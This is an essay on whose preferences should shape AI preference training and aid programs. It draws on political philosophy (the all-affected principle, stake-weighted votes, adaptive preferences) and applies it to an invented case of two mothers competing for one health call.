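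Berber and Oğuztüzün, in *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, created 5,000 imaginary Americans, called "villagers", modelled largely on US Census data and each given an age, income, education level and personality traits. Each villager had a preference between responses to ten everyday problems involving money, work and relationships. The researchers used DPO to train Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on these 50,000 preference pairs. They then used a copy of the same model to judge how well the answers before and after training matched each villager's preferences.

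Training improved the match by 0.075 less for relationship problems than for money problems, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also helped villagers with more education slightly more, but only with relationship problems. If real people showed the same pattern, pooled preference training would favor those who already have advantages.

The education effect is tiny, however, at 0.0008 per unit of education. It is statistically significant because there are so many villagers. Its t-statistic, which measures the effect against its uncertainty, is 3.9, and values above about 2 usually count as significant. With 500 villagers, it would be about 1.2. Because the villagers are simulated, a larger sample adds more output from the same model rather than evidence from more people. The p-value therefore measures how consistently Llama 3 associates education with certain answers.

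The pattern remained when Berber and Oğuztüzün hid or shuffled the villagers' profiles in the judge's instructions, which makes it less likely that the judge alone produced it. This result doesn't show that real people have these preferences, and the researchers list a comparison with human data as future work. Their data set is useful for one of its intended purposes, testing whether a training method treats groups differently when the preferences are known in advance.

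Studies that did compare models' answers with people's give reasons to be cautious, especially when the people are poor. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to US opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models tuned with human feedback answered most like liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT could match the average answers in an American survey, but its answers varied much less than real respondents' and changed with the wording of the prompt and over time.

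These studies tested models that are now old, and current ones may imitate Americans better. Poor people in rural India or Ghana are harder to imitate, since many of them have written little or nothing that a model could learn from. Too little variation in the simulated answers would also be a serious fault here, because a simulation could get the average value of a child's life right and still miss the people who reject the trade altogether. Bui and colleagues' simulated medical professionals had a similar fault.

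Program designers could check a simulation before relying on it by surveying a sample of real beneficiaries and having the model predict their answers without seeing them. They would then compare the predicted and real answers in each group, looking at the spread as well as the average. A good simulation of the 2019 survey would have to reproduce the wide gap between Kenya and Ghana in the share of people who never chose the cash. But those results have been public for years, so a model may reproduce them from its training data, and a fair test would need a new, unpublished survey. Until a simulation passes such a test, its answers should not count as beneficiaries' votes, though it can help researchers find confusing questions before they send interviewers out.

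## Arguments over whose preferences should count

A survey or a workshop can establish what beneficiaries want, but not how much their wishes should count against the judgement of a nurse or a donor. Political philosophers worked on that question long before AI developers needed an answer, and much recent writing on AI borrows from them.

An invented case makes their arguments easier to compare. A phone program for mothers has one live call left this week, and two women could get it. Asha is 19, is pregnant for the first time and has stopped listening to the recorded messages. She wants the call. Meena is 34 and had pre-eclampsia in her last pregnancy, so she is more likely than most women to develop it in this one. She still listens to most messages. When a health worker asked Meena who should get the call, she said it should go to a younger woman, because she herself had managed before.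 A planner that maximises listening would choose Asha, while a midwife would choose Meena.

### A say for everyone affected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray) traces the idea to a maxim of Roman law and its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Its premise is that people should have some control over what shapes their lives. A shared decision shapes the life of everyone it affects, whoever formally makes it, so all of them should help to make it. Warren (2017) writes in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that a person without a say is likely to be subject to forces she can barely control.

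Dahl had doubts about the implications of giving a say to everyone affected by a decision. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much. The remark has seemed less odd since 2025, when a decision in Washington ended most of the aid that many African clinics relied on.

The principle also excludes people who are not affected. Rubenstein (2024), in *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations*, points out that it would usually give an aid organisation from a rich country no say, because the organisation's own basic interests are not at stake. On that view, GiveWell's donors should not have had a 60% share in deciding how much a death counts at each age. But an organisation can hardly help without having influence, since even one that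 only funds local groups chooses which ones. If it stays away, it may fail to help with a problem its own donors made worse.

The main difficulty is defining "affected". The philosopher Robert Goodin showed in 2007 that the obvious definition, everyone a decision actually affects, is circular. Suppose a program has to choose between phone calls and a bus to the clinic. The decision affects people along the bus route only if the bus wins, so nobody could list the voters until after the vote. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin therefore includes everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". He accepts that this would ideally give everyone in the world a vote on everything.

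Goodin thinks the extra voters would do no harm, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. That assumption fails for preference-based fine-tuning. OpenAI's labellers had little at stake in most of the answers they compared, yet they agreed with each other far more often than they would have by choosing at random. Labellers with no stake can share a culture and a set of instructions, and their choices then push the model in one direction instead of cancelling out.

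A narrower definition is more practical. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, counts only the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. For a phone program, this would mean counting the women it could enrol and their families. Rubenstein also counts only effects on a person's basic interests. This deals with a counterexample from an Australian National University seminar, *Thesis Proposal Review*, in which Sherlock bets £500 that Mary will accept John's proposal, so her answer affects him even though he has no right to a say in it.

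### Votes in proportion to the stakes

Even among people with basic interests at stake, some have far more to lose than others. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose giving each person power in proportion to her stake. They argue that equal votes show equal respect when stakes are roughly equal, but otherwise leave some people at the mercy of others who hardly care about the result.

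Suppose the program asks 100 mothers to choose a rule for its calls. Ninety are first-time mothers like Asha, and each gains 1 unit if first-time mothers get priority. Ten have had a serious complication, like Meena, and each gains 12 units if women with complications get priority. If each woman has one vote, the first-time mothers win by 90 to 10, but if votes are weighted by how much each woman stands to gain, the women with complications win by 120 to 90.

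Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that such a vote always picks the option with the greater total benefit, provided that people vote in their own interest. In its simplest form, the proof takes one line:

$$\sum_i v_i\,|d_i| = \sum_i d_i$$

Here dᵢ is how much better the first rule is than the second for person i, and is negative if the first rule is worse for her. Her vote vᵢ is +1 for the first rule and −1 for the second, and her weight is the absolute value of dᵢ. If she votes for the rule that is better for her, her vote times her weight is dᵢ. The full version measures benefits on a scale where the same gain counts for more if the person is worse off.

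Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, support weighting votes by stakes but reject the extra weight for people who are worse off. They argue that a billionaire with many investments would not necessarily get the most votes, because a stake is not a sum of money. A few poor people who could lose a place essential to their way of life may have more at stake than the billionaire.

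Someone has to measure the stakes before preferences can be weighted by them. The figure of 12 units for Meena would probably come from a doctor's estimate of her risk, so weighting by stakes gives back to experts some of the power that mothers had gained under the all-affected principle.

Goodin and Ana Tanasoca have a rival proposal that avoids this by giving everyone the same voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Each mother might have ten points to divide between this rule and other questions, such as what time the messages arrive. If the ten women with complications put all their points on this rule and each first-time mother puts one, the women with complications win by 100 to 90. But if they play down their danger, as Meena did, and put only eight points each on the rule, they lose by 80 to 90.

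### Expertise and the right to decide

The case for leaving the decision to staff is that they know more than mothers about which calls prevent harm, and they have to answer for the results. John Stuart Mill made a related argument about whole countries in 1861, proposing extra votes for educated people because he thought they judged better and more impartially. But he added that the educated must not be able to outvote everyone else. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call his scheme unacceptable, although they too favor unequal votes.

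AI developers could do something similar with labellers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, mention giving more weight to experienced evaluators, and ask whether democratic norms such as equal votes should apply to AI feedback at all. For a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights in 1982:

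$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here p is the probability that a voter is right, and the formula assumes that voters err independently. A midwife who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a mother who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The midwife outweighs five mothers who disagree with her, but not six.

The formula works for judging whether Asha or Meena is more likely to develop pre-eclampsia, because people can later check who was right, but it cannot settle whether Meena's risk matters more than Asha's fear and inexperience. A midwife has no record of being right about that, so nobody can give her a value of p. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring that someone should be in charge because she knows more.

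Defenders of expert authority can reply that many disagreements about what matters are disagreements about facts. A program can test this if, for example, staff prefer a message about danger signs and mothers prefer one about bus fares. It could tell the mothers what the staff have seen go wrong, then ask again. If most mothers changed their minds, missing information would explain most of the gap, but if few did, the staff would need another reason to overrule them.

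Staff responsibility may be a reason to give staff preferences more weight, since staff have to keep within a budget and face the family if a woman dies. That is a good reason to give them the final decision, but it does not justify deciding without finding out what the mothers want.

Critics often call such decisions paternalistic, meaning that they override an adult's choice for her own good. Mill opposed this in *On Liberty* (1859). But the label fits only some of a phone program's decisions. Giving Meena's call to Asha is not paternalistic, because it sets one woman's interest against another's. Phoning Meena despite her answer is mildly paternalistic, though she can hang up. A clearer case is spending money on calls for women who would rather have the bus fare, on the grounds that calls are better for them.

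### When deprivation shapes what people ask for

In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although widows were generally among the most deprived people in India. The economist Amartya Sen used these figures to argue against judging people's welfare by what they say about it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government program encouraged them to discuss it.

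Sen and Nussbaum argue that people who cannot change their circumstances often stop wanting what they cannot have. They then ask for what seems attainable rather than what would help them most. A program that gives people what they ask for will therefore give the least to people with the lowest expectations. Meena's modest answer may reflect such lowered expectations, and a reward model would treat it like any other label.

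Developers sometimes hope to correct stated preferences by predicting what people would want if they knew more. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that this may not correct wishes that have adapted to oppressive conditions. Such wishes do not necessarily rest on a factual mistake, so more information may not change them.

Outsiders can misuse this argument to dismiss anything a poor woman says. Whether she asks for little or for something they dislike, they can say she has adapted. They may also misread a sensible bargain, since a woman who eats last may want the food but need her husband's support more.

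The philosopher Serene Khader answered this objection in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) by limiting which preferences outsiders may question. The preference must be incompatible with a basic level of flourishing, the person must have formed it in conditions that made flourishing difficult, and there must be reason to think she would change it under better conditions. Meeting these criteria gives outsiders grounds to discuss the preference with her, but not to overrule her. Khader also rejects the assumption that people with such preferences cannot think for themselves.

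By this standard, GiveWell could not discount the never-switchers in Kenya and Ghana as victims of deprivation, because refusing to trade a child's life for cash is compatible with flourishing. Meena's answer is more doubtful, since untreated pre-eclampsia can kill her. The health worker could ask whether she would want a call if two were available. If she says yes, she values the call and is giving it up for Asha out of generosity, not because she doesn't need it. If she says no, the health worker could ask whether she knows that pre-eclampsia often returns.

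### Standards in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. They take on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each person's choices, and the AI system's, satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, that everyone holds the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Its objective must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, the numbers that represent how much they prefer each outcome:

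$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the assumptions, because people often cannot place everything they value on a single scale. The theorem also doesn't supply the weights. Comparing Asha's gain with Meena's takes a moral argument that utility theory alone does not contain.

They also point out that labellers often are not stating their own preferences. Someone who marks the more helpful of two answers is applying a standard of helpfulness, which may have little to do with what they would want as a user. If preference-based fine-tuning already teaches standards, the people with an interest in each kind of system should negotiate its standards openly. For the call planner, they might agree that every woman with an earlier complication gets a call within two weeks and that every woman gets at least one call during her pregnancy. Agreeing on two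 such rules is probably easier than agreeing on the exact value of every call.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025) similarly argue in *A Matter of Principle* that the common aim of a "helpful, honest and harmless" system is incomplete when the system's actions affect several parties with different interests. They think developers have to justify a system to the people it affects, and that the right principles are those that come out of a fair process for handling people's claims.

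Under one account, fairness could even require a lottery. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on algorithmic decisions, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Since a program cannot split one call between two women, it could split the chance of getting it. If Meena's claim is four times as strong as Asha's, she would get an 80% chance and Asha 20%. With a similar pair of women every week for 50 weeks, about ten calls would go to women like Asha, who would get none if the program always chose the stronger claim. A lottery is attractive when claims are close, but it is hard to justify when one woman's life may be in danger.

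Many of the people affected by negotiated standards will not be at the negotiation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could follow the norms people would hypothetically agree on, which would also avoid constant meetings. But someone then has to guess what an absent mother would accept, so she again depends on a stand-in.

Meena may also have a weak bargaining position. If a fair agreement only has to leave everyone better off than no agreement would, a program that phones a mother once a year could count as fair if she has no other health service. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's more demanding test, which requires giving each person a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. Meena could reasonably reject a rule that ignores her medical history.

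This test protects absent people only if the negotiators apply it honestly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that technical methods are not enough and call for participatory design and democratic bodies with authority over AI systems. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that neither crowdsourcing, nor human feedback, nor a written constitution makes an AI system's answers legitimate where people reasonably disagree about morality, according to *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), a summary of their article by the research group MINT.

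### Representatives whom nobody elected

Mothers cannot vote out a foreign donor or dismiss a charity's director. In *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007), Rubenstein notes that holding an organisation to account normally means being able to penalise it, which weaker parties cannot do to much stronger ones. She argues that, since inequality will not end soon, weaker parties need a second-best arrangement, which she calls surrogate accountability. A third party, such as a court, a regulator or a newspaper, imposes the penalty on their behalf. Kenya's Ombudsman did part of this job by getting the health authority to disclose the variables in its formula.

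Rubenstein thinks this is usually worse than accountability to the people themselves. She also doesn't believe that an aid organisation has to be a good representative. *The Economist* once asked who had elected Oxfam, the British aid organisation. In *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, she replies that the real question is whether such organisations misuse their power, not who elected them.

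A third party can also push for the wrong thing. *Accountability-by-proxy in transnational non-state governance* examines labour-rights schemes in which consumers and activists hold managers to account on workers' behalf, and finds that the workers do not always welcome the resulting policies. A donor that penalised the phone program for low listening figures would in a sense hold it to account, but would also push it to direct every spare call to women like Asha.

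The philosopher Linda Alcoff argues in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991) that speakers' social position affects both what they say and how seriously others take it, so a privileged person who speaks for the poor can drown them out. But she rejects the conclusion that people should speak only for themselves, because staying silent can also mean abandoning someone. She asks speakers to examine why they want to speak and how their position shapes their words, to remain answerable for what they say, and to look at its effects. A donor could start by asking mothers whether listening is what they want the program to improve. San organisations in South Africa solved part of the problem by making researchers go through the San Council.

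Conitzer and colleagues describe ways for affected people to choose their own representatives, or at least be represented by people like themselves. If developers cannot get feedback from everyone, they could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. Alternatively, they could let people elect representatives, or let each person delegate the right to give feedback to someone they trust, who may delegate it further.

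A small random sample can easily miss a minority. If one mother in ten has had a serious complication, a random sample of 20 mothers has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of including none of them. Program designers can avoid this by deciding in advance how many women to include from each group. Delegation, where each woman chooses someone to speak for her, would suit women with little time. One might choose her sister and another the midwife, and they could change their minds later. But a husband who controls the phone could pressure his wife to choose him.

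Conitzer and colleagues also propose training a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. Developers could then simulate a group that matches the whole population and combine its predicted ratings. They hope this would work as long as the simulated people come from the same population as the people in the training data. That condition is most likely to fail for mothers who have never given feedback.

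### Who gets the call

The table applies each argument to Asha and Meena.

| Argument | Who gets the call | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected has an equal vote | Asha, because first-time mothers are the majority | Weighting votes by stakes |
| People with knowledge and responsibility decide | Meena, if a midwife decides | Leaving it to a planner whose goal is listening |
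| Deprivation shapes what people ask for | Meena, unless she knowingly gives up the call | Her answers to further questions |
| The parties agree on standards | Meena, if they put serious medical risk first | A lottery, or a standard based on listening |
| Someone holds the decision-maker to account | Either, if the reasons stand up to scrutiny | Who does the scrutinising |

Most of the arguments favor Meena once her medical risk counts. But if the program does not record earlier complications, nobody can give her vote extra weight, and a midwife who looks at the call list has no reason to pick her. The choice of what to record can therefore determine whose preferences count before anyone considers these arguments.

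The arguments lead to different answers if Meena understands the danger and still wants Asha to have the call. In a vote, Meena's choice would count for Asha. Under Khader's conditions, the health worker would have little reason to keep questioning Meena if she has a good plan for getting care. A midwife might still insist on phoning.

A reasonable compromise is to offer Meena the call first, since otherwise she has no chance to accept it. A recorded message could explain that pre-eclampsia often returns and let her press a key to talk to someone. If she declines, the health worker phones Asha. This would not maximise listening, but it respects Meena's choice without relying on a single modest answer.

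### Newborns and others who cannot state a preference

Meena can give up her own claim to the call, but her baby may also need it. In the vote among 100 mothers, suppose that 8 of the 12 units at stake for each woman with a complication belong to her baby, while the first-time mothers' units are all their own. The women with complications win by 120 votes to 90 when they also vote for their babies, but would lose by 90 to 40 if they voted only for themselves. If Meena gives up the call out of generosity, she also gives up her baby's share, and it is much less clear that she has the right to do that.

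Goodin's principle covers babies because it gives a say to everyone whose interests are affected, not only people who can vote. He proposes guardians for those who cannot act for themselves. A good guardian needs to know what is in the child's interest and care enough to act on it. Parents usually care enough, but that alone does not make them good guardians. Goodin suspects that grandparents might be more disinterested guardians than parents. However, they may also know less about infant feeding, like the mother-in-law whose advice one Indian mother followed instead of the program's. Conitzer and colleagues similarly suggest that small children may need dedicated representatives.

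Expert knowledge carries more weight in decisions about newborns, who have no stated wishes to set against it. Doctors can estimate whether a very premature baby will survive intensive care and with what disabilities, but their expertise can't determine whether the treatment is worth the suffering it causes. Asking what the baby would agree to doesn't help either, because a newborn has no values from which to infer an answer.

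Researchers could measure how often relatives who speak for unconscious adults were right about what the patients wanted, because the patients had given their own answers for comparison. A newborn has given no answers, so nobody can measure a guardian's accuracy this way. A program can only check whether the guardian's choices turned out well for the child.

Goodin prefers to protect future generations, whom no guardian can know personally, through fixed duties that today's majority may not vote away. A health program could protect newborns in the same way by requiring a visit within a week to every baby born under 2.5 kg. Mothers' votes or a reward function would decide only how to use the remaining visits. The rule would apply even if no mother asked for it and no planner's sentence mentioned it.

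Preference data on infant care need a similar separation. A mother who compares two messages about feeding may choose the one that is easier for her or the one she thinks is better for her baby, and an ordinary preference pair does not record her reason. The program could ask her which message is easier for her and which is better for her baby, and record the answers separately. It could then check her answers about the baby against what is known about infant health, and take her word for what is easier for her.
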